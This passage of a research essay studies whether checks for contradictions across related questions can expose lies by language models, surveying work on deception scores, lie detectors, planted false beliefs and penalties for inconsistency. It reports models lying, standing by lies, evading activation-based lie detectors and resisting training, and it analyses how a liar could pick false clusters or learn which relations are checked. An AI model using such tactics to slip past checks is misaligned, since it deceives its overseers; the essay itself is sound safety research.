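Mitchell and colleagues replaced the hand-collected relations with guesses from a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In their system, ConCoRD, the guessed relations raised the F1 score of the larger of two question-answering models from 0.855 to 0.931, while the hand-collected relations raised it to 0.905. An overseer may therefore not need to write every relation by hand, at least for simple facts.

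The kind of relation that helped depended on the model. With contradictions alone, the smaller model's score rose from 0.831 to 0.892, while with implications alone it fell slightly to 0.827. This would be expected of a model that answers yes too often, since answering yes to everything satisfies every implication. But the larger model gained more from implications.

ConCoRD's other graphs are split into small, separate pieces. One has 6,751 questions about 725 images, or about nine per image, with no relations between images. In another test, Mitchell and colleagues gave the system an anchor, a sentence from a reliable document that was fixed as true. Each piece contained only the anchor and four candidate answers to one question. Anchoring raised the best model's F1 score from 0.332 to 0.351.

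### A graph grown from one question

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the relations too. Their system, REFLEX, starts with the possible answers to a multiple-choice science question. It asks the model for statements that would together imply each answer, then for statements that would imply those, up to five levels deep. It also links each statement to its negation and links the possible answers so that ideally exactly one is true.

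The paper gives an average of more than 350 statements and 80 constraints per question. These numbers can't describe one connected graph, because 80 constraints on three statements each could connect at most 161 statements. The count may leave out the links to negations. The procedure for building the graph is a better guide to its density. It adds each new statement through one relation, so the graph is nearly a tree, and in a tree the average statement takes part in fewer than two relations.

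Every relation in a tree is a bridge, so a model could falsify a whole branch and leave at most one contradiction.

REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96% on three sets of questions, while accuracy hardly changed. On a development set, removing the implications lowered consistency from 96.1% to 93.8%. Removing the two-way links to negations instead lowered it more, to 90.4%.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found a missing rule in about 30% of them. In one, the system concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung, because it never produced the rule that one lung is enough. A lying model could leave out such a rule on purpose, or deny it when asked. REFLEX has no anchors and takes both the answers and the relations from the model, so it can find contradictions in what the model says but can't check it against an independent source.

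### Groups of forecasts and chess positions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on questions that nobody can yet answer. It uses 1,220 forecasting questions in 380 separate groups. The table gives the share of groups in which each of two models from that time broke the relation between the questions by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

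| Relation | Groups | Questions in each | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 175 | 2 | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 104 | 4 | 31% | 13% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 50 | 5 | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 4 | 69% | 59% |

If every pair of paraphrases and every pair of years counts as a relation, the average degree is about 2.3, but many of those relations follow from others in the same group. Asking GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation cut negation failures to 3%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17% and Bayes failures to 69%.

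Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns makes no difference to play, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In a test on 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases. A search aimed at large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low average failure rate is a poor guide to the worst answers.

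In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered versions of their criminal record. In 78 cases it denied bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The question graph is a set of stars, each linking an original record to its ten altered versions, and its average degree is about 1.8.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated the process. They started with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A model then combined these into 5,000 groups of two to four questions, covering ten kinds of relation. For example, the probability of P plus the probability of Q must equal the probability of "P or Q" plus the probability of "P and Q".

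The definitions of the ten relations imply that the groups have 15,000 places. Original questions fill about 7,000 of them, so each original question appears in about 5.6 groups on average. If every new question appears only once, the graph has about 9,200 questions with an average degree of 1.6.

The shared questions could join the groups into a larger connected graph. Four of the ten relations directly link two original questions, which makes up to 1,200 links among the 1,000 news questions, or an average of 2.4 links for each question. But closely related questions are more likely to be paired, and if all four relations used the same pairs, the average would be only 0.6. A random graph develops a giant connected piece once the average passes 1. Paleka and colleagues score each group separately, so their results don't depend on whether the groups connect.

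The size of a violation is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. The threshold for a failure is equivalent to giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks. The known outcomes of the original questions served only to measure accuracy, not as anchors. Across forecasters, violations of one rule about conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the website questions. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 with error on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

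Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question. They built another 3,000 groups from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, which have no anchors yet.

### Related questions written by models

By 2026, researchers could generate related questions automatically for almost any fact. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to write three kinds of neighbouring questions from a question and its correct answer. Some ask about attributes of the correct answer, some about its logical consequences, and some require picking it out from similar alternatives. A second model rejects questions that are unclear or merely rephrase the original.

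The resulting graph is a star whose central question is an anchor, because its correct answer is known from the start. This suits a test of how firmly a model knows a fact, but it is less suited to exposing a lie, because the overseer must already know the answer and many of the relations start from that answer. For example, if the true answer is Marie Curie, a neighbouring question might be whether Marie Curie was a physicist, and a model that falsely names someone else can still say yes without contradicting itself.

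*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of the claims in a single answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A false claim leaves those that rely on it unsupported, but they may still be true, so the arrows alone don't produce contradictions.

Forecasting systems still usually treat related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a system that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% but a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The paper describes such incoherence as the norm for forecasters based on language models. It proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts, which could help an overseer decide which answer to doubt.

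Checks on probabilities also need some tolerance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four rules on pairs of statements, and no model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of pairs on any subject. The test allowed deviations of only 10⁻⁸, so trivial differences counted as failures. But a looser test gives a liar more room. If equivalent forecasts may differ by ten percentage points, they can drift 30 points across a chain of three relations without failing a check.

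### How the densities compare

| Graph | Questions | Typical or largest piece | Relations per question | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Coherence Maximization (Alpaca) | 2,048 | 2 questions | 1 | None |
| BeliefBank | 12,525 | About 147 known facts on one animal or plant | About 7.4 | Only in a brief test |
| REFLEX | Over 350 for each exam question | One exam question | Probably under 2 | None |
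| Fluri and colleagues, forecasts | 1,220 | At most 5 questions | About 2.3 | None |
| Paleka and colleagues | About 9,200 | Unknown | About 1.6 | None |

The figure for BeliefBank is an average over all 601 statements, and the facts about one animal may be more or less densely connected.

A computer can check every relation in graphs of this size. If the relations were exact and honest models never contradicted themselves, one two-way relation per question would be enough to expose a lone lie. But GPT-4's answers broke about one negation relation in ten. At that error rate, an overseer with 10,000 questions needs about 24 two-way relations per question to keep misjudgements rare. BeliefBank has less than a third as many per question, and its relations are one-way. A lone lie would break about two of them if it broke a quarter, as in the earlier example with random implications.

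In most of these graphs, covering up a lie takes only a few more lies: one in Alpaca and at most four in the forecasting groups of Fluri and colleagues. BeliefBank's degree is well above 2.46, the threshold at which random three-question parities start to force large numbers of answers to change, but its implications and exclusions restrict answers much less than parities do.

### Measuring expansion

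None of these projects reports edge expansion, a spectral gap or a minimum cut for its graph, and nobody seems to have measured them since. A graph made of separate pieces has an edge expansion of exactly zero, so it doesn't need measuring. We don't know how well the larger pieces expand, or whether Paleka and colleagues' question groups form a large piece when joined.

Both they and the makers of BeliefBank released their data, so someone could estimate the edge expansion of these graphs. The first step is to merge repeated questions into one node, provided that the overseer will hold the model to one answer, and then find the connected pieces. For each piece with two-way relations, half the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Laplacian is a lower limit on the edge expansion. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue assigns a number to each question. Sorting the questions by these numbers and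 cutting the list at each point in turn splits them into two groups. The smallest ratio, over all the cuts, of edges between the groups to questions in the smaller group is an upper limit on the edge expansion.

BeliefBank's relations are one-way, so they need a more direct test, which is possible because the correct answers are known. A researcher could reverse each of the 12,525 answers in turn and count the relations violated. They could then choose some facts as anchors and compute the directed minimum cut for each of the others, to find weakly connected questions that can't be identified from an average.

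All these measurements cover only the relations that someone has listed. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* notes that the model must generally discover which questions bear on a given answer. The institute also says it is unknown whether consistency over subsets of a fixed size is enough for overall consistency. The false claim that RSA-2048 is prime shows the difficulty, because an overseer must consider all the ranges together to see that the denials are inconsistent.

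An overseer could estimate how many relations are missing by having two people or models list them independently. If one lists 300 relations, the other lists 200, and 60 appear on both lists, the total is probably around 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Two language models trained on similar text would tend to find the same relations and miss the same ones, so the estimate would probably be too low.

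## Do language models keep up a lie across related questions?

The density of a graph determines what a liar would have to do to stay consistent, but not whether a language model will do it. Few researchers have tried to measure whether models keep up a lie across related questions, so we often have to infer it from studies with other aims.

### A chain with one missing link

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, come closest to measuring this directly. They gave models puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle lists facts, such as "Lucy can contact Brenda", in random order and gives three rules. Anyone who can contact a person can also reach everyone whom that person can contact. Contact in one direction doesn't guarantee contact in the other. If the facts don't connect two people, they can't make contact. The people and facts form a directed graph, and the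 model has to say whether a path leads from one person to another. The names are random, so the model can't answer from memory.

In some puzzles the facts form a complete chain, and in others one link is missing. For example, Lucy can contact Brenda, who can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, but nothing links Brandon to Anna. The correct answer to whether Lucy can contact Alice is therefore no. A follow-up in the same conversation asks about two people who are closer together but still on opposite sides of the gap, such as Brandon and Anna, so the correct answer is again no.

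The question graph here has two nodes, the long question and the short one. As long as only the missing link is in doubt, both questions have the same correct answer. If a model falsely answers yes to the long question, answering no to the short one exposes the false answer, while answering yes again conceals it.

One of the two scores that Wu and colleagues calculate, the *deceptive behavior score*, is the probability that the model answers the long question wrongly and the short one correctly. A model that followed every false answer to the long question with a matching false answer to the short one would therefore score zero, as would a model that made no mistakes. The score also leaves out conversations where only the short answer is wrong, because Wu and colleagues think these are more likely to be guesses. An overseer would still see a contradiction in those conversations.

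The *deceptive intention score* compares complete chains with broken ones. Let a and b be the shares of complete and broken chains that the model gets right when the question is "can A contact B?", and let a′ and b′ be the same shares when the question is whether A cannot contact B. Then

*intention score = ½ log((a/b) × (a′/b′)).*

Using both wordings cancels out any general preference for "yes" or "no". A positive score means the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook them. A model that got 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken chains right in both wordings would score about 0.41.

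Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from seven companies on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 puzzles of each type and length. The table gives the behaviour scores of six OpenAI models for chains of ten people. The last column is the geometric mean of the other two.

| Model | "Can contact" | "Cannot contact" | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.379 | 0.584 | 0.470 |
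| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.174 | 0.280 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.415 | 0.174 | 0.269 |
| o3-mini | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| o4-mini | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With the "can contact" wording, GPT-4.1-mini gave a false answer and then contradicted it in 71.5% of conversations. Even if it answered both questions falsely in every other conversation, it contradicted at least 71.5% of its false answers to the long question. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives at least 45%. The geometric mean can also hide contradictions. The score for o3-mini is zero even though it contradicted itself in about one in ten "cannot contact" conversations.

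Contradictions became more common as the chains grew longer. They appeared at around 20 people in stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at five in weaker ones such as Phi-4. In the weaker models they became rarer again on the longest chains, where the models seem to have guessed. Both scores stayed close to zero for o4-mini, even with 80 people. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to score lower on both measures, but size explained only about a third of the variation. Both overall scores were higher for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o, so newer models weren't always better.

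Shorter follow-ups generally produced more contradictions. An overseer who suspects an answer should therefore look for neighbouring questions that are much easier than the original.

### Lies or failed reasoning

Wu and colleagues warn that neither score alone shows deception. A model that can't follow a long chain and guesses may have a high behaviour score, and a model that makes the same honest mistake every time may have a high intention score. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception. The two scores tended to rise together across the models, with a rank correlation above 0.69.

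But a model could score high on both measures, and so look deceptive, without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose it assumes, without checking, that a long list of contacts forms a complete chain. It will get the complete chains right and the broken ones wrong, so its intention score will be high. On the short follow-up it can easily check the link, so its behaviour score will be high too.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation at least as well as it fits deception. In one puzzle with 80 people, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 3,130 characters of reasoning, in which it listed an invented link among the real ones, described it as given, and concluded that contact was possible. On the easier follow-up, it wrote 19,033 characters, never mentioned the invented link, and answered correctly. For 40-person chains with the "can contact" wording, reasoning on the long question averaged 29,337 characters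 overall but 6,484 in the conversations that ended in a contradiction, so the model may have given up early on the hard question.

Wu and colleagues also added a hint that the user believed a path existed. This made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B more likely to invent links but hardly changed how often they contradicted themselves. Contradictions seem to depend more on difficulty than on a motive to please the user.

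An overseer might not care whether these were lies or mistakes. But a model has no reason to cover up a mistake, so the experiment may overstate how often related questions would expose a deliberate lie.

### Lies told on request

Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2023 by telling models to lie. After each lie, they asked one of 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" or "Is your answer accurate?" GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80% of the time without being told to. The rate was above 90% when the prompt had the model write private thoughts before each answer.

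These follow-ups are neighbours of the original question, and standing by the lie when answering them is a compensating lie. It is about the easiest kind to tell, because the model can repeat itself without working out what else would be true if the lie were.

Training can also teach a model to keep up a lie. A version of GPT-3 that learned to lie from single questions and answers stood by its lies 47% of the time. Another version, trained on conversations that also included a follow-up question and an answer confirming the lie, stood by its lies every time.

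GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the true answer when the questioner repeated the original question after three or four unrelated ones. It often did so after the questioner told it that it could stop lying, or discussed with it whether lying is ever permissible. It never admitted that it had lied. The version with private thoughts kept lying even after the unrelated questions. This suggests that questioning may also work less well on current models, which commonly reason before they answer.

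A liar can also avoid contradictions by committing to less. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which a player questions two AI agents, one assigned to tell the truth and the other to deceive. In 415 completed games, the deceptive agent gave shorter answers, hedged more, and asked the player a question 0.36 times per turn, compared with 0.12 for the truthful agent. Vague answers and questions in return leave an overseer with fewer relations to check. The deceptive agent was following instructions, so these habits might not appear in a model that lies for its own reasons.

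Researchers now include follow-up questions in the data they use to develop lie detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) pairs honest and deceptive first answers with honest and deceptive answers to a follow-up, in all four combinations. The follow-ups come in 13 categories, some of which ask the model to commit to the implications of what it has said. Such data could show whether a detector works equally well on lies that the follow-up answer exposes and lies that it covers, but not how often models cover their lies, because the researchers generated the answers to fill each combination and a third of the follow-up answers are template text.

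### Questions with no logical connection

In their main result, Pacchiardi and colleagues detect lies using questions unrelated to the lie. After a suspected lie, they ask the language model a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation each time. A simple statistical model then estimates from the answers whether the earlier statement was a lie. They trained it only on answers GPT-3.5 gave after being asked to lie or tell the truth.

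Accuracy here is the probability that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy was close to 1 on new questions of the same type. It fell to 0.76 in 52 role-play scenarios, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed, that gave the model a reason to lie but didn't instruct it to.

Ten of the 48 questions were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. A version of the detector that used only the yes-or-no answers to these ten scored 0.99 on lies told under a general instruction to lie, 0.68 when the model was told to lie about one topic, and 0.53 in the role-play scenarios. A model told to lie about everything will also lie about Venezuela, but a model that lies to sell a dog has no reason to. The false answers to unrelated questions seem to have come from the general instruction, not from the first lie.

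An overseer therefore can't expect a purposeful lie to affect logically unrelated answers. To force a contradiction or another lie, the overseer has to ask questions logically related to the suspect answer.

Unrelated questions could still help where no relations exist. For example, a model that lied about a secretly deleted test result might respond differently to other questions afterwards. Even questions with no clear answer, including one in an invented language, raised accuracy in the role-play scenarios to 0.81 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Nobody knows why this works, so it is hard to say whether it will keep working.

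When asked outright whether it had just lied, GPT-3.5 never admitted it. A model's internal activations as it answers are more informative. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the answer to "Did you lie in the last message?" On a data set of varied deceptive responses, its median balanced accuracy was 0.82. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79. These probes look for signs of lying inside the model, so even a perfectly consistent story may not defeat them.

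### Falsehoods over a long project

A single follow-up question can't show whether a false story grows. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consulting project with 14 tasks, each building on earlier ones. One model did the work, with up to three attempts at each task, and a second supervised it. Unexpected events, such as lost survey data or an investor's deadline, put the first model under pressure. A third model then read the whole record and marked each deceptive exchange.

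Each of 11 worker models did the project 20 times. The share of exchanges marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The models deceived mostly by making things up, rather than by withholding information or being evasive.

Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a worker drifts from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrects it, eventually invents information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the source round when it cited documents. The model kept getting the citations wrong, then said it had "internalized the requirements". This looks like a compensating lie, but the supervisor could still see the wrong citations.

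Reading the whole record up to each point revealed 7.1% more deceptive exchanges than reading only the step after each unexpected event. Some of the additional cases were omissions or false statements several turns later. An overseer who compares answers only within a short stretch of conversation would miss these.

The deception rates don't measure how many of the lies were supported by other lies. A model that invented ten unrelated statistics could have the same rate as one that invented ten to support a single false claim. The verdicts also come from a language model, and they include exaggeration and evasion as well as outright falsehood.

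### Planting a falsehood and looking for its consequences

Researchers can control the experiment better by choosing the falsehood themselves. They change one of a model's statements or beliefs, then ask the model about the consequences. For example, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines whether a model trained to believe that a new planet was discovered in 2025 predicts that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

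Knowledge editing, the most direct way to plant a falsehood in a model, alters the model's weights to replace one association with another, such as changing France's capital from Paris to Rome. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that such edits often don't update the facts that follow from the change. When this happens, the question graph contains one false answer that contradicts many others.

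In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing with two other methods of planting a false claim, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 claims, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first alternative put a persuasive description of the false claim in the prompt. The second, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trained the model on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true. It used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

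One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models applied it to related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven, give advice on safety in bakery kitchens, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The edited models did poorly on such tests, often picking up only one aspect of a claim. The prompted models and those trained on documents usually answered consistently with the false claim.

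The two successful methods gave different results when a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim was false. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents mostly stuck to it and sometimes tried to convince Claude that it was true. In a related test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made little difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

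Models were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An overseer could find that contradiction by asking about the same fact in two different ways.

The variety of the training documents also mattered. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions about the claim, but the falsehood spread much less to related questions. Two models could therefore give the same false answer to a direct question, while only one contradicted it when asked related questions. The varied documents also stated many of the claim's implications, so the model didn't have to infer them all.

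Even with this method, changes do not always spread far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Attitudes may spread differently from facts, and the two results are hard to compare because their topics differ.

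### Why a planted belief isn't a lie

A model that lies has to keep track of both what is true and what it is claiming. A model with a planted false belief may not have to, because it can answer each related question from that belief. Planted beliefs therefore show how consistent a model's false answers can be when it does not also have to keep track of the truth.

Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to lying by telling a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well on open questions about the claim, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and it stopped asserting the claim once they removed the instruction.

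A model that pretends because of one instruction has little reason to continue when another tells it to be critical, but a model with its own reasons for lying might keep up the lie. These results therefore may not show that liars in general abandon a false claim more easily than believers do.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) makes it harder to distinguish pretending from believing. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to adopt whatever false fact appears in a special part of its prompt. One such fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. If the model has adopted this fact, it should give a high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

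When asked simple questions about facts it had seen only in the prompt, the original model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt 9% of the time. After training on 100 other facts, it did so 65% of the time, and after training on 10,000, 86% of the time. The model was less likely to stand by a fact when a user told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. Models trained on documents about a single fact were more likely to stand by it.

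Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source. This made the model more resistant to the two rebuttals. They caution that the reward may have taught it to hide where the fact came from without strengthening its belief in the fact. An overseer who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the model believed the fact more or just hid its source better, and in either case the false answers would be more consistent with each other.

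### When another model asks the questions

People can't write follow-up questions for every answer, so researchers have also used one model to question another. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of cross-examination in *LM vs LM* to find factual errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such methods might fail when the questioner knows less than the liar, for instance if the lie is about private information.

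In the debates in *Believe It or Not*, Claude could identify the planted claims as false and point out contradictions, but the other model often kept its position. Someone reading the exchange could still use those contradictions, so an overseer should judge the answers rather than wait for the model to concede.

Slocum and colleagues also tried questioning without telling the questioner what the falsehood was. A second model talked for four turns with a model that had been told only that it had recently trained on false information. This helped identify the planted claim in some cases. Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs often worked too, because the training documents used words of surprise unusually often. A lie a model made up itself might not leave that trace.

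### What better models would change

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Better models will solve longer chains, so contradictions on these puzzles should become rarer simply because more of the answers are right. We could not tell from that whether the same models cover their lies.

The signs of lying that Pacchiardi and colleagues found in answers to simple factual questions are also unlikely to last, since they had already nearly vanished when GPT-3.5 lied for a purpose. Planted beliefs may last longer. Slocum and colleagues tested several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models held planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to hold facts supplied in a prompt less firmly, because they are more likely to detect conflicts with their existing knowledge.

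How much a dense graph helps expose a lie depends on how reliably a model can keep up the lie on each neighbouring question. Suppose a lie has d two-way relations, and the model gives the matching false answer to each neighbouring question with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that none of these relations exposes the lie is then c^d.

| Chance of covering each neighbour (c) | No contradiction with 5 neighbours | No contradiction with 20 neighbours |
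|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 kept up its lies about 80% of the time on the easiest possible follow-up questions. At that rate, 20 related questions would almost always expose a lie. A model that kept up the lie on 99% of related questions would usually avoid detection, unless its extra lies contradicted its answers to more distant questions.

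The independence assumption is probably too favourable to the overseer. A model that answers from one coherent false picture, as those with planted beliefs seem to, will tend to keep up the lie on either nearly all the neighbours or hardly any. Wu and colleagues asked about only one neighbour per puzzle, so we can't tell from their results which is more common. If a model draws all its answers from a single false picture, checking 20 relations may reveal little more than checking one.

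## Does penalising contradictions train a model to be honest?

An overseer can also train a model against contradictions by reducing its reward whenever a check finds one. Whether honesty then earns the most reward depends on how much extra reward a lie can bring, how large the penalty is and how often the checks catch a lie.

### When a lie costs more than it gains

Suppose the model answers every question in a graph in each training session. Before any penalty, a session that contains a lie earns at most g more reward than an honest one. The overseer subtracts P if a check finds a contradiction, which happens with probability q when the model lies. The expected gain from lying is therefore at most g − Pq, so full honesty earns the highest expected reward if Pq is greater than g.

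Training may stop slightly short of this optimum. Suppose the average reward per session ends up within ε of what full honesty would earn. If a share x of the sessions contain a lie, they reduce the average by at least x(Pq − g). This can't be more than ε, so

*share of sessions that contain a lie ≤ ε / (Pq − g).*

The bound comes from simple averaging, so it holds for any training method that gets this close to the optimum. If Pq is at most g, there is no bound, because the penalty may not outweigh the gain from lying.

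The table uses P = 1, g = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. The first two values of q are for an overseer who secretly checks 14% of the relations in Graph A (the ring of 100 clusters). The third is for an overseer who only audits 300 of the 10,000 answers, with the same penalty for a lie.

| Lie | Chance of detection (q) | Average loss from lying (Pq − g) | Largest share of sessions with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
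| One false answer, 20 contradictions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11%, or 1 in 900 |
| A whole false cluster, 2 contradictions | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.48%, or 1 in 210 |
| One false answer, audits only | 0.03 | −0.02 | No limit |

A larger penalty would help in the last row. With P = 10, lying would lose 0.25 on average, and the limit would be 0.4% of sessions. But ε is in the same units as the reward, so some of this benefit would disappear if larger penalties also made training less precise.

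### From average accuracy to a chosen lie

To see what the graph adds, suppose the overseer could score every answer and rewarded the model for the share it got right. One false answer in a session of 10,000 would lower the reward by 0.0001. A model within 0.001 of the optimal reward could give ten false answers in every session, always including one about the safety test.

The contradiction penalty punishes a single lie much more heavily, because one broken relation can incur the full P. The bound holds for any lie the model could tell if q is the lowest chance of detection among them. In Graph B (the expander) with two anchors, every lie set leaves at least 20 contradictions, so q is 0.95. In Graph A with one anchor, the model can choose a false cluster, which reduces q to 0.26. Without an anchor, the model can reverse every answer in either graph, so q is zero.

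The bound limits how many sessions contain a lie, but the model may be able to choose which ones. If fewer than one session in 900 asked about a safety test, the model could lie in all of those sessions and stay within the limit. The overseer would have to ask about safety tests more often in training, or show that training also gets close to the optimum on those sessions alone.

### Contradictions in honest answers

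So far an honest session has incurred no penalty, but honest models contradict themselves too. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each one in four ways. One question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its rewordings is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. A model passed a group only if it answered the original and all four rewordings correctly.

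GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but passed only 60.3% of the groups. So in at least 38.6% of the groups, it answered the original correctly but got a rewording wrong. GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the groups and o4-mini passed 96.9%. Double negatives are harder than most relations an overseer would use, and newer models may do better. But even small error rates add up over many checks.

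o4-mini answered the original question correctly but a rewording incorrectly in 1.7% of groups, or roughly 0.4% per rewording. At that rate, checking 14,000 relations would turn up about 60 contradictions in a completely honest session. The model would receive the penalty P every time, whether or not it lied.

The overseer could instead apply a fixed penalty for each contradiction. A lone lie in Graph B would add an average of 2.8 contradictions to the usual 60, a count that varies by chance by about eight either way. Over many sessions, the difference might still affect training. A false cluster in Graph A would add only 0.28, so the penalty per contradiction would have to be more than 3.5 times g for that lie to lower the model's average reward.

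Penalising honest contradictions also changes the best policy for a model. A model that has made a mistake can avoid the penalty by correcting it, changing true answers to match it, or refusing to commit. When Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. Unless training also penalises refusals, a penalty on contradictions could encourage more of these answers.

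### Checks that the model learns to avoid

The bound also assumes that q stays constant during training. Cundy and Gleave tested a similar incentive in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a detector that reads a model's activations. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1. In the notation above, g is 1 and P is 3, so honesty should have the higher expected reward if the detector catches more than a third of lies.

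In practice the detector had to catch far more lies. Models that tried out answers and learned from the rewards lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector caught less than about 75% of the lies in the original data. They had learned to tell lies that it missed. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made them more honest. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, without trying out their own, also lied much less.

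Rewording a lie shouldn't fool a consistency check, but training could teach a model which relations the overseer checks. If the overseer checked the same 14% of Graph B's relations in every session, roughly 490 questions would have no checked relation, and q for a lie about any of them would be zero instead of 0.95.

Training can also teach a model to tell compensating lies, as it did with the version of GPT-3 that stood by every lie. A penalty on contradictions could reward the same skill.

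### Stopping short of the optimum

In their safety case for debate, Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show about training. One of their four main claims is that training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. The others are that a model in such an equilibrium makes few mistakes, that further training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

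The first claim requires evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee and say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable one. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the concern that models could avoid such strategies. Models trained to underperform selectively resisted reinforcement learning on some tasks while keeping their performance on related ones.

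Even a model that isn't resisting training could get stuck giving false answers. Suppose it has learned a false story about a whole cluster in Graph A, which leaves two contradictions. If it corrects one answer whose 20 relations are all inside the cluster, the number of contradictions rises to 22. The penalty therefore discourages that correction, although correcting all 100 answers in the cluster would remove every contradiction. A low penalty that has stopped falling is therefore weak evidence that the model has become honest.

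The safety case assumes that each remaining error has the worst possible effect. At the bound of 0.11%, 10,000 sessions could include 11 with lies. The developer would have to show that the lies in those 11 sessions would be tolerable even if they were chosen to do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage by resetting the agent's isolated computers between projects, so that its errors can't build on each other.

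They also note that some debate protocols, such as cross-examination, already punish inconsistent answers. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, does not, and they hope future work can combine the two.

### Rewarding any coherent story

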